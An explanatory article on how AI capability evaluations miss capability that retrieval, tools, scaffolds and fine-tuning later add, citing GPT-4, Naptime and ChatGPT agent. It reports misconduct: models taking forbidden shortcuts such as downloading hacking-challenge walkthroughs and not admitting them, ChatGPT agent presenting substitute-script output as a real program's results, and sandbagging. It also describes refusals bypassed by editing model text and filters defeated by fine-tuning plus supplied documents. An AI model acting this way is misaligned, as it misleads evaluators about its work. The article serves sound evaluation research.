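# AI system components left out of capability evaluation that later add capability

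## What a capability test includes and what it leaves out

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, run these tests before a release, in part to find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns input text into output text. The tests never cover the weights alone, because someone has to decide what text goes in, what happens to the output and how many tries the model gets. Every part of this setup other than the weights as tested is a component, such as a tool the model can call, a store of documents it can search, a memory of earlier work or the software that connects these parts. Further training after the test also counts as a changed component.

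The tested configuration is the exact model, components, settings and budget that the evaluators use. When they leave out a component, on purpose or by oversight, they in effect presume it inert, meaning they assume it adds nothing that matters to the result. Often this does no harm, but sometimes a developer or user adds the component later, and the system can then do things that the test did not show.

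### GPT-4 in March 2023

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, it gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluations team later became METR. ARC wanted to know whether the model could replicate autonomously, which means getting money and computing power, copying itself to new servers and keeping itself running. Its researchers put the model inside a program that the *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document OpenAI published with the release, calls a "simple read-execute-print loop". The program let the model run code, reason in writing before it acted and delegate work to copies of itself. The tasks included a phishing attack on a particular person and setting up an open-source language model on a new server. ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at autonomous replication.

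In that configuration, ARC could not fine-tune the model, which means training it further, usually on far less data than the original training used. ARC also lacked the final version, which could take in more text at once and, in some cases, solved problems better. OpenAI acknowledged that both improvements were relevant to what had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI did consider added components in another test, in which an outside expert connected an early GPT-4 to a set of chemistry tools and, starting from a leukemia drug, found alternative compounds that were for sale. But for autonomous replication, OpenAI wrote that ARC still had to test the final model and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reach "a reliable judgement". The introduction reports that a preliminary evaluation found the model "probably not yet capable" of replicating, but it doesn't list this remaining work.

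On 23 March, OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT (Willison, 2023). OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* introduced a web browser, a Python interpreter, and software for searching a developer's own documents, along with services from a dozen outside companies. A week later, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards uploaded Auto-GPT, a free program that ran GPT-4 in a continuous loop to pursue a goal. A similar program, BabyAGI, followed on 2 April (Latent Space, *The Anatomy of Autonomy*). Kahn's *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (2023) explained that these programs chained prompts together and used a searchable database as a kind of memory. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told Kahn that language models were "quite limited" but that agents built on them were "potentially much more powerful".

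None of this shows that ARC got the answer wrong. The early uses Kahn listed were things like sales prospecting and preparing for podcasts, and the most immediate danger Etzioni saw was a large bill. ARC's follow-up, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, is better evidence. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues tested GPT-4 as released, with a more elaborate program around it, and their agents still completed only the easiest of twelve tasks. They judged these agents far from capable of autonomous replication, but wrote that their results "do not upper-bound the risk from a particular model" and that they had not used the versions of GPT-4 that supported plugins. The later checks, as far as they went, did not overturn ARC's conclusion, but the configuration ARC had tested was out of date nine days after GPT-4's release.

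### One task, step by step

Following a single task through a working agent helps show where components enter. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, is a convenient example because *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes in detail how it works. Suppose a user asks it to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file.

Before the model receives that request, the scaffold (the software around the model, often called a harness) places it at the end of a much longer input. The rest of the input contains general instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of which folders and network connections the agent may use, any standing instructions the user has saved, and the name of the current folder. Software then converts the text into tokens, the numbered fragments of words that a model processes.

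The model's reply is either a message to the user or a tool request. Here it is a request to print the contents of the README. The model cannot open the file itself because all a language model can do unaided is "emit text", as OpenAI put it in the plugin announcement, so another process has to act on the text. The scaffold runs the command, appends the output to the input and sends it all back to the model, which can then output a request to edit the file. The cycle repeats until the model replies with a message and no tool request. A single user request can take hundreds of tool calls, so the input may approach the limit on how many tokens the model can handle at once, called its context window. When that happens, Codex replaces the accumulated history with a condensed version and continues.

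Retrieval finds passages in a document store or on the web and adds them to the input. Memory adds text from the system's own earlier work. Tools operate between one reply and the next input. The scaffold determines what the input includes, whether a failed command is retried, and when to stop, while the inference budget (the tokens, attempts, time or money the system may use on the task) limits the number of rounds. Fine-tuning happens before any of this and changes the weights, so the same input can produce a different reply.

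A score from such a test therefore measures the model and harness together. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines evaluating an agent as evaluating "the harness and the model working together". In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the model when the models are of similar strength. They cite differences of up to 15 percentage points from the scaffold alone on one programming benchmark. This is a position paper, but its more modest complaint, that published scores name the model and leave out the harness, holds whether or not the stronger claim is true.

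### How a component comes to be presumed inert

Evaluators seldom state the assumption that a component such as web search will add no capability. They usually make it implicitly, most plainly when the component is absent from the system they test. ARC, for example, had no fine-tuned GPT-4 to test. Components that nobody has built yet are harder to deal with, because evaluators cannot list them among the things they skipped.

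A component may also be installed but switched off. Bolin's sample tool list for Codex includes a web search tool with external web access set to false. OpenAI's first code interpreter for ChatGPT ran without an internet connection, a restriction OpenAI imposed for safety and acknowledged limited what the tool could do. A test of such a system holds only for the settings it was run with, and settings are among the easiest things to change.

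A document store or memory can be turned on and working but contribute nothing because it is empty. OpenAI's retrieval plugin came as code that each developer connected to their own files, notes and emails, and a search returns no passages until someone adds documents. The database that Auto-GPT used as a memory could store the agent's earlier responses, but a new agent has none. An evaluator can therefore correctly record that a system had a memory even though the test showed, for practical purposes, only what the system could do without one.

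The last way to leave out a component, and the easiest to overlook, is to include only a weak version of it. ARC's loop was a real but crude scaffold. Kinniment and colleagues deliberately made one of their scaffolds as simple as possible, so when the record of a task outgrew the context window, the program dropped the earliest actions. Another of their scaffolds could hand subtasks to new copies of the model, each starting with a clear context, and pass messages between them. Codex condenses old material instead of dropping it as the simple scaffold did. A checklist that recorded only whether a scaffold was present would not distinguish between these systems. Simple parts are cheap and make it possible for other people to reproduce the result, which are decent reasons to test with them, but the score then reflects the simple part. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without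 expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) sort such later improvements into five types and suggest that a release decision may need to account for the capabilities they could add.

A model can also score low for reasons unrelated to missing components. It may refuse the task or deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, testing guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for developers of the most advanced models, lists both as explanations to rule out before interpreting a low score as low ability. In these cases, the tested configuration already has the ability, but the model doesn't show it. When a component is left out because it is presumed inert, the model may be performing as well as it can, and the system lacks the ability until someone adds the component.

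Refusals and missing components need different remedies. When their agents refused, Kinniment and colleagues replaced a sentence such as "I cannot complete this task" in the model's text with a statement that it would make a plan, then let it continue. In one phishing run they met ten refusals, about 6% of the agent's actions. Such editing could not have given an agent a browser it lacked. People confuse the two problems partly because "elicitation", meaning work done to bring out a model's best performance on a task, covers efforts to solve both. Fine-tuning is hard to classify because it can both remove a refusal and teach a skill.

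### Missed capability

A little notation makes the gap easier to discuss. Write S(M, c) for the score of model M in configuration c, averaged over enough runs that luck plays little part. Let c0 be the tested configuration. Let R be the set of reachable configurations, meaning all those that the developer, users or attackers could plausibly build around the same model within a stated budget and time. Then:

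missed capability = (the maximum of S(M, c) over all c in R) − S(M, c0)

Zhang and colleagues use a similar notation, B(M, H), for the benchmark score of model M under harness H. The letter c covers more than H, since it also includes the contents of the document store and the memory, any later fine-tuning, and the inference budget.

The formula takes a maximum rather than an average because a person who wants to misuse a model needs only one configuration that works. The budget and time limit matter just as much, because without them R would contain every system that anyone could ever build around the model, and the quantity would be useless. Missed capability can be zero, but it cannot be negative as long as c0 is in R.

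All numbers in this example are invented. A developer tests a model on 100 hacking tasks and considers it dangerous if it solves at least 40. R covers whatever a user could assemble in six months for $10,000.

| Configuration (invented figures) | Tasks solved | In R? |
|---|---|---|
| c0: simple scaffold, no web search, empty memory | 20 | yes |
| c0 with web search | 31 | yes |
| c0 with a memory filled by earlier tasks | 24 | yes |
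| c0 with a better scaffold | 28 | yes |
| c0 with twenty extra tools | 17 | yes |
| c0 with web search and a better scaffold | 45 | yes |
| The same, plus fine-tuning | 58 | no, too expensive |

The missed capability is 45 − 20, or 25 tasks. The developer's test score was half the danger level, but a user with a search tool and a decent scaffold could exceed that level. An evaluator who added the components one at a time would have stopped at 31, which is still below it. Adding the twenty extra tools made the system worse, so that result doesn't affect the maximum. If the price of fine-tuning then falls below $10,000, the last row enters R and the missed capability rises to 38, even if nobody changes the model or reruns a test.

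Nobody can fill in the whole table for a real model, because R is far too big and some of its members do not exist yet. The best score anyone has obtained so far is a lower bound on the maximum.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

If a system solves a task, the model can do it in at least one configuration, and later failures don't change that. If the system fails, the evaluators have learned only that this configuration fails. They would often like to conclude that no reachable configuration succeeds, but that is a claim about every member of R, and they have checked only one or a handful.

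Repeating a test does not show what a model could do with components the test left out. If an agent fails all of 100 independent attempts at a task, its success rate in that configuration is, with 95% confidence, below about 3%. After 1,000 failures, the bound falls to about 0.3%. Neither bound applies to the same model with a browser attached. A long run of failures may not reflect the agent's ability at all. Anthropic warns that when a leading model fails every one of many attempts, the usual explanation is a broken task.

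Successes need checking as well. The grader might have accepted a wrong answer, or the questions might have leaked into the training data. A success also shows only what the task measured. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026), written from a biochemist's perspective, treats evaluations as laboratory experiments whose results hold for the conditions tested. It gives the example of a model that can spot errors planted in published laboratory protocols, which is not direct evidence that the model could help someone rescue a failed experiment. Components added later can turn a failure that passed these checks into a success, but they don't undo a success that passed them.

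The importance of omitted components depends on how the test result is used. A company advertising a coding agent can point to the tasks the agent completed, whatever the test left out. A developer that assumes a model has a dangerous capability, and adds safeguards accordingly, loses little if the test underestimates that capability. The omission matters most when a developer says a model is safe because it cannot do something harmful, since that claim depends on the test not underestimating the model.

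Developers do make that argument, in more than one form. The Frontier Model Forum describes a comparative form, in which a new model counts as acceptable if it performs worse than an older one that developers already consider safe. This has some merit if the older model has been in public use, since users have had months to build things around it. It still assumes that added components help the new model no more than they helped the old one. In another form, which the Forum calls a bottleneck assessment, experts name a skill that stands between a novice and severe harm, such as laboratory technique, and the developer tests whether the model can supply it. A finding of low risk then means that the obstacle would remain even if the model were widely shared. That finding applies to all of R, because anyone might build on a widely shared model, including attackers, but the test may have covered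 little more than c0.

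## Document stores and web search

Retrieval adds text to a model's input, so it can supply facts that the weights do not hold. Shao, He and colleagues (2024) used a typical setup in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*. Before any questions came in, they cut their documents into passages of 256 words, and a small separate model, called a retriever, turned each passage into a list of numbers. Passages on similar subjects get similar lists, so a program can search an index of these lists by meaning. The retriever then converted each question in the same way, and the program picked the three passages that matched it best. The program placed these passages before the question, with the best match last, and the language model answered from the combined text.

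Older search software ranks documents by the words they share with the query, without using the lists of numbers. In web search, the model writes a query, receives links with short extracts, and then requests the full text of some of the pages. An agent can repeat this many times before it answers. Neither procedure changes the model's weights.

### One model, many stores

In 2022, Borgeaud and colleagues built RETRO, a language model designed to draw on a store of about 1.75 trillion tokens. Shao and colleagues point out that Borgeaud's team used the full store only to test how well the model predicted text, and used a small Wikipedia store for other tasks. Shao and colleagues gathered 1.4 trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers and code to find out how a store of similar size would affect ordinary models' performance on ordinary questions.

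The version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion weights scored 64.1% on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, without a document store. Its score rose to 72.9% when it could search Wikipedia and to 77.0% when it could search the full store, but fell to 62.3% with a store of scientific preprints. With fewer than 100 billion tokens to search, it also beat a version of Llama 2 nearly twice its size that had no store.

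The gain was much smaller on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects, where the score rose from 45.8% to 49.3%. Pythia, an older and weaker family of models, stayed near random guessing on that exam even with retrieval. Shao and colleagues suspected both that such questions need reasoning as well as facts and that their store lacked the right textbooks. *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (2025) supports the second explanation. It reports consistent gains on reasoning tests from a compact and carefully built store, for models of 8 billion to 70 billion weights. An evaluator who sees no gain from one store therefore has little evidence about whether a different store would help.

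### Hard research questions

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are deliberately hard to find on the web. Live search engines change constantly, so it is hard to tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or better search. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) therefore built *BrowseComp-Plus*, which pairs 830 of the questions with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. Annotators checked that the collection held the evidence for each answer, and the researchers added distracting documents on related subjects. They then kept each model the same and changed how it found documents.

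| Model | Search by matching words | Search by meaning | Evidence documents supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.58% | 35.42% | 93.49% |
| GPT-5 | 55.90% | 70.12% | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.54% | 36.14% | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.49% | 10.36% | 83.25% |

The configuration in the last column is hardly reachable in practice, since somebody had to know which documents held the answer. But it shows that Qwen3-32B's difficulty lay mostly in finding the evidence, because it could usually answer once it had the right documents. When it had to search for them itself, it averaged less than one search per question, while GPT-5 averaged more than twenty. A better search tool, or a user who finds the documents, removes much of this difficulty.

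Smaller details of how a model accesses documents also affect its score. GPT-4.1 normally received only the first 512 tokens of each document, and a tool for opening whole documents raised its score from 35.42% to 43.61%. Adding documents did not reliably help. When Chen and colleagues expanded the collection to 9.8 million documents, Qwen3-32B with the better retriever fell from 10.36% to 7.11%.

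The simplest way to measure what search adds is to test a system with and without it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, testing Alibaba's research agent, Tongyi Deep Research, on six sets of medical questions. On MedQA, where the agent already scored 89.00% without search, search added only about two points. On 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, it raised the score from 15.44% to 24.83%. Wang and colleagues also cite a rise from 25.4% to 38.6% for xAI's Grok 4 on that exam. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026), in *LiveNewsBench*, cite a rise from 24.8% to 30.7% for GPT-5. The two models were about eight points apart with search, after scoring nearly the same without it, though this comparison is rough because the figures come from separate reports.

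*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), a small but cleaner experiment, found that search reversed the ranking of two models. Llama-3.1-8B beat Qwen3.5-9B on French trivia without search, 51% to 47%, but lost with search, 63% to 79%. This is a problem for the safety argument that a new model is acceptable because it scores below an older one. If the developer compared the two without search, the new model may outscore the older one once users add search.

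Search can also make a system worse. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) describes a preliminary experiment, with only 25 questions per dataset, in which four models made numerical estimates on subjects including personality and health, with and without web access. Search made the estimates worse overall. Claude Sonnet's median error rose by 140% and Gemini Pro's by 77%. GPT-5.2, the weakest of the four without search, appeared to improve, but the change was not statistically significant. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports that search also lowered accuracy on safety benchmarks. On one of them, SafetyBench, a model's chat interface was less accurate than its API without search but more accurate with search, 84.4% to 80.6%. Testers therefore have to run a system with and without search to find out which is better.

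### Deep Ignorance

In all of these cases, nobody had tried to keep the facts from the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when developers do try. Researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford trained several models of the same design from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens of training text. One model received unfiltered text. For the others, software first removed documents likely to teach knowledge related to biological threats.

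The strictest filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage and 9% in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a second program reviewed the documents flagged in the final stage and restored those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test whose questions are harmless in themselves but serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on this test, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that never showed the model the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version and showed no apparent loss on tests of general ability.

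The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text for up to 10,000 steps, which took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. Scores could rise, but they remained "well below the no-filtering baseline", O'Brien wrote in a post about the work. Earlier safeguards had consistently failed within several hundred steps. One of them, circuit breaking, trains a finished model so that harmful material disrupts its internal processing. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned on unrelated text, which did not change the filtered models' scores.

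Filtering had held up against 300 million tokens of training, but it failed when the researchers supplied a single abstract in the input. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question from each of 1,000 biology abstracts, meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. Models received only the question in the closed-book condition and both the question and the abstract in the open-book condition. The filtered models performed well in the open-book condition, as the unfiltered one did. Circuit breaking blocked this route, and models that combined it with filtering resisted answering even when the answer was in their input. But no combination of defences held when the researchers first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the passage.

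The open-book test made the attacker's task easy because each abstract contained the answer. It measured reading, but not finding sources, combining them or doing laboratory work. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that if a search tool can fetch harmful text, a person could use that tool without the model, so the model probably adds little. This argument is reasonable for a fact on a single public page, but less convincing for questions like those in BrowseComp, where most of the work is finding the answer and the agent does that work.

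*Deep Ignorance* gives unusually strong support for the claim that a model's weights lack some piece of knowledge, up to a stated amount of fine-tuning. The claim fails for a system built on those weights as soon as someone attaches the right documents. A closed-book test measures the system with an empty document store, but the reachable configurations include every store a user could plausibly connect. A developer who relies on missing knowledge therefore has to show either that users cannot get the documents or that the system still fails when evaluators supply them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could use this effect by opening a database of sensitive knowledge only to trusted users, so that customers with the same weights would have different capabilities.

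### Answers that leak through search

Web access can also make a test overstate an agent's capability, because the answers may be online. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its past test logs for cases of this. One of the tests, Cybench, consists of challenges from past hacking competitions in which the agent must find a secret string, called a flag. Many of the competitors had published walkthroughs. In one log, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough, searched it for the format that flags follow, and submitted the string it found. CAISI identified three such cases for GPT-5, one for OpenAI's o3 and none for the other models. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) puts the total at 0.3% or more of the Cybench logs, too little to change any conclusion about those models.

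Models try to look up answers more often than they succeed. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it analysed sometimes tried a forbidden shortcut in hacking tests, and that searching the internet for solutions was a common one. Answers to older question sets are also easier to find. Wang and colleagues found that the agent could retrieve the answers to nearly a quarter of the medical exam questions in MedMCQA.

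Their results on Humanity's Last Exam give a rough estimate of how much of the gain from search is real. Search raised the number of correct answers from 23 to 37 out of 149. Their detector found a page that gave away the answer for only three of the 149 questions, so even if all three were answered correctly because of those pages, eleven of the fourteen extra correct answers would remain. The detector missed about one in six leaks when they checked it by hand on another question set. Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks inflate scores by up to 4%, which would still leave more than half of the nine-point gain.

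What counts as a leak is not always clear. Wang and colleagues include cases in which the agent finds the article a question was written from, although in everyday research that would be a successful search. CAISI asks whether the agent used information that would be unavailable in the setting the test simulates. By that standard, a walkthrough is a leak because an attacker breaking into a real network has no published solution to follow, but a journal article is not a leak if any user could find it.

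To separate added capability from leakage, evaluators can run the same tasks with search off, with search on and the known leaks blocked, and with unrestricted search. The rise from the first run to the second is added capability, and any further rise in the third is mostly leakage. Anthropic compared unrestricted search with blocked search for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp. An improved detector flagged eleven problems that the system had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and the system still solved eight. The overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

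Blocking web access also prevents agents from using the web legitimately, as CAISI's agents did when they consulted software documentation and an online database of factored numbers. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes a compromise in which coding tests run offline, while agents in hacking tests can install software and visit approved sites. It also acknowledges that for some tasks, full access is the most realistic way to measure a model's maximum capability. A test limited to a short list of approved sites can therefore understate the capability of a system that will have the whole web.

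Another option is to freeze the web. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gives agents doing engineering tasks a searchable copy of the web dated 1 October 2026. Models tested next year will have the same pages, though the copy does not control for what they learned in training. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan instead write new questions about news events that happened after the models' training, so old leaks and memorised answers help little. But a model without search is unlikely to know last month's news, so a large gap between scores with and without search shows that the agent can look things up, and is weaker evidence that it can do harder research.

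Evaluators still need to read the logs, whichever method they choose. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defends this practice. Asking the model is a poor substitute because the models AISI questioned did not consistently admit to their shortcuts.

### What to record about a store

The tester should record which sources the model could search, not only that web search was on. Llama 2's TriviaQA score ranged from 62.3% to 77.0% depending on which documents it could search. For a private store, the tester should list the sources or, better, keep a frozen copy. For the open web, the tester should record the name of the search service and the list of blocked sites. The record should also include the retriever and how much of each document reaches the model, as both made a large difference to GPT-4.1's results.

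A document store needs to be dated, sometimes to the exact day. *LiveSearch* (2026) poses financial questions with fixed wording and recomputes the correct answers from live data. Over three consecutive days, the correct answer changed for 70% of the questions. A tester who grades answers from today's search against last week's answer key will mark correct answers wrong.

Depending on the system, only the developer can add documents, or each customer can, or, on the open web, anyone who can publish a page. Some agents also add their own notes. No test before release can cover files that customers connect later, as OpenAI's retrieval plugin allows.

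Finally, the tester should record whether the store can grow after release, because if it can, the score applies only to the store as it was on the day of the test. Otherwise, the result holds for as long as the rest of the system stays the same. For a store that can grow, O'Brien and colleagues' open-book method lets the tester check the effect of a later addition with little effort. The tester puts a document that the store lacks into the input by hand and checks whether the model can use it.

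## Tool access

Web search is one of many tools, all of which work through the same loop of requests and results that Codex uses. The model receives only a description of each tool and, later, the text it returns, so anyone who controls the input can add a tool without changing the weights. The model's request is sometimes a malformed string, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and the scaffold has to handle that too.

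Some tools do tasks that models do badly, such as exact calculation. *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), which presents a set of security tests from Meta, describes language models as "relatively weak at symbolic and mathematical reasoning" but able to write code that makes up for it. A model asked to convert a number into 32 binary digits may get a digit wrong. The same model can write a line of Python that converts the number correctly, provided that something runs the code.

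Running code also lets a model correct its mistakes. If the scaffold runs a program and returns the error message, the model can fix the failing line in its next reply, which it cannot do if it must write the program in one go. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, recommended letting models interact with the software they examine for this reason, since many wrong answers are nearly right.

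Other tools let a system act. A browser can submit a form or buy something, and a model connected to laboratory equipment could run an experiment. The highest biological risk tier in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes models that "can be connected to tools and equipment" to produce a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. This wording covers equipment that nobody has connected yet, so testing a model with only the tools already attached cannot rule that tier out.

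### CyberSecEval 2 and Project Naptime

Part of CyberSecEval 2, which Meta published in April 2024, measured whether models could exploit flaws in software. Bhatt and colleagues randomly generated most of the challenges as self-contained programs of about 100 lines, so that no model could have memorised them. Each came with a working solution, hidden from the model, to guarantee that it was solvable. The model received the source code and had to reply with a single input for the program. It could not run anything, and the required answer format left no room for written reasoning.

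Most models scored zero on the buffer overflow challenges, in which an input too long for its allotted memory has to overwrite a neighbouring value. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that the models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states". They ran the exploitation tests without a code interpreter, although they remark in the same paper, in a part about the abuse of code interpreters, that code can make up for weak calculation.

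In June 2024, Glazunov and Brand reran two categories of these tests with Naptime, a system they had built to imitate how a human researcher works. It gave the model a browser for navigating the source code, a Python interpreter, and a debugger that showed what the program did with a given input. A fourth tool let the model report success, which the system then checked automatically. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps. The table gives the buffer overflow scores out of 1.00, based on the best of several attempts.

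| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

Google advertised an improvement of up to twentyfold, comparing the 0.05 in Meta's paper with the 1.00 that GPT-4 Turbo reached in ten or more attempts with Naptime. The multiple is about thirty-five with one attempt on each side and five with twenty, so the exact number isn't very informative. The gap is clearer from the fact that no model fully solved a single challenge under Meta's prompt, even in twenty attempts, and every success was partial.

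Tools account for only part of this improvement, because Naptime also let the models reason in writing and try things over several steps. Glazunov and Brand report no run that separates these changes, so their results don't show how much the debugger or the interpreter contributed alone.

Naptime seemed to help much less in the other category, in which the model had to make a program crash. Before adding any tools, Glazunov and Brand added software that reliably stops a program when it misuses memory, which made crashes easier to detect. This doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score on one attempt, from 0.16 to 0.32. Naptime raised it to 0.36 on one attempt and 0.76 on twenty. They then noticed that some challenges had a much easier solution than Meta intended. After they repaired the challenges, the score on twenty attempts fell from 0.76 to 0.55, compared with 0.32 without Naptime. On a single attempt,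 Naptime now added only 0.06, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with it than without, scoring 0.22 instead of 0.27. The interpreter and debugger may have helped more with the buffer overflow challenges because those require an exact length and an exact value.

The weaker models gained little in the buffer overflow tests. Glazunov and Brand suspected that a model needs a certain level of ability before it can coordinate several tools. If so, a tool with no measurable effect on one model could still help its successor. But the prompt was also partly responsible. When they explicitly told Gemini 1.5 Flash to find a vulnerability and exploit it, its score over twenty attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

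Meta's practical conclusion initially held up better than its scores. Glazunov and Brand agreed that models needed substantial progress before they could affect a security researcher's daily work, because a real program, unlike a test challenge, is not guaranteed to contain a flaw with a known way to reach it. That conclusion was out of date by November 2024, when Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, had found a previously unreported flaw in the database software SQLite, early enough for its developers to fix it before release. Willison noted in *From Naptime to Big Sleep* that the system was based around Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had scored 0.01 on the buffer overflow tests in Meta's format.

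By 2026, researchers were testing general coding agents on real software. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) ran six leading models and three coding agents on long security tasks. The runs found three real vulnerabilities and earned a $20,000 bounty from Google. *SWE-Test* (2026) cites a report from Anthropic that current models can find meaningful, previously unknown flaws in well-tested software without a specialised harness. But a coding agent that can run commands already has the interpreter that Meta's test lacked, so this claim is weaker than it may sound.

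*SWE-Test* has one mode that supplies only source code and a point in the program that the agent's input must reach, and another in which agents work continuously for 12 hours. Reporting both kinds of result shows what the model can work out from reading code and what a working agent achieves. Unlike in Meta's tests, a score based on a list of known flaws is biased in the newer tests, because nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains.

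### ChatGPT agent

Google's researchers added tools to models that were already public, whereas OpenAI took the tools into account before it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. The product combined a new model from the same family as o3 with a visual browser, a terminal for running code, and connectors to outside sources such as Google Drive. Under OpenAI's internal rules for severe risks, a model reaches the High threshold in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) applies the High rating to "this launch". According to Fortune (2025), ChatGPT agent was the first OpenAI product to receive that rating.

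OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the threshold had been crossed. It described the decision as precautionary, since earlier models had been close to the threshold and this one was a little better. Many test results were unremarkable. On 350 questions about fixing failed virology experiments, the agent with browsing did no better than earlier models. It had the best score on questions about faulty laboratory protocols, but still scored below the median expert's 42%. Browsing helped somewhat on questions about tacit laboratory knowledge.

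SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, found the clearest gain. Its testers found the agent about level with o3 on most tasks, and better on tasks that required retrieving and combining several sources. On ten very hard biology questions that depended on a thorough literature search, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. The question set was small, and it favored the agent because SecureBio chose questions that o3 usually got wrong. Still, the testers thought the ability to combine sources gave the agent some new capabilities that a malicious user would find particularly useful.

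An accident during testing supports the same conclusion. While SecureBio was running two other question sets, the product apparently changed, and the agent began answering after a single reasoning step of about 15 seconds, without its usual long chains of searches and code. Its scores dropped below o3's. The weights may have stayed the same throughout, though this is not clear from the card.

This result supports rating the product, because the improvement appeared mainly where the agent used its tools, and a test of the model without them could have missed it. However, SecureBio compared a new model with tools to an older model, so its results cannot show how much each change contributed. OpenAI made a fairer comparison elsewhere in the card, where it gave o3 a browser as well for tests of factual accuracy. With the browser, o3 scored better than in its own system card, which had covered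 the model without browsing.

OpenAI treated tools differently in its cybersecurity evaluation of the same product, which it rated below High. The agent had a terminal with standard hacking software, but OpenAI concentrated on runs without browsing so that the agent could not look up published solutions. In these runs, it performed about as well as o3. Excluding browsing was sensible, but it means the cybersecurity rating is based largely on runs without one of the product's main tools. OpenAI acknowledged that additional scaffolding could raise the scores substantially.

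OpenAI later applied the High rating to models as well as to the product. It treated gpt-5-thinking as High in biology, "similarly to ChatGPT agent". In August 2026 it rated new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna High in both biology and cybersecurity. It had to distinguish these versions by month because its coding product still used the July versions under the same names.

### Missing packages and surplus tools

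An agent may have a tool that does not fully work. InterCode is a set of hacking exercises in which an agent runs commands and code. Transluce, a research organisation that makes software for reading agent logs, found that GPT-4o kept trying to use Python packages that the test environment lacked. Installing them raised its success rate from 68.6% to 78%. Kirgis and colleagues cite this as a 10% improvement, though the difference is 9.4 percentage points. InterCode is an old test, and *SWE-Test* mentions an analysis in which about 14% of one leading model's solutions showed signs of leakage. This casts more doubt on the absolute scores than on the improvement, because GPT-4o faced the same exercises before and after the packages were installed.

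According to Kirgis and colleagues, tool errors account for more than half of the failed tasks in many agent evaluations. Fixing every tool would not turn all of those failures into successes, because some errors come from the model misusing a working tool. Others come from bugs in the tools. In one airline customer-service test, the tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed the price but not the cabin. UK AISI warns that a pass rate alone can understate an agent's capability when there are bugs like this.

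A missing package is one of the easier faults to find because the failed request appears in the log, but some failures are harder to notice. When ChatGPT agent could not install a protein design program during SecureBio's tests, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's results. A grader who checked only whether the answer was plausible might have passed it. Marking it as a failure would still not show whether the agent could have used the program if it had been installed.

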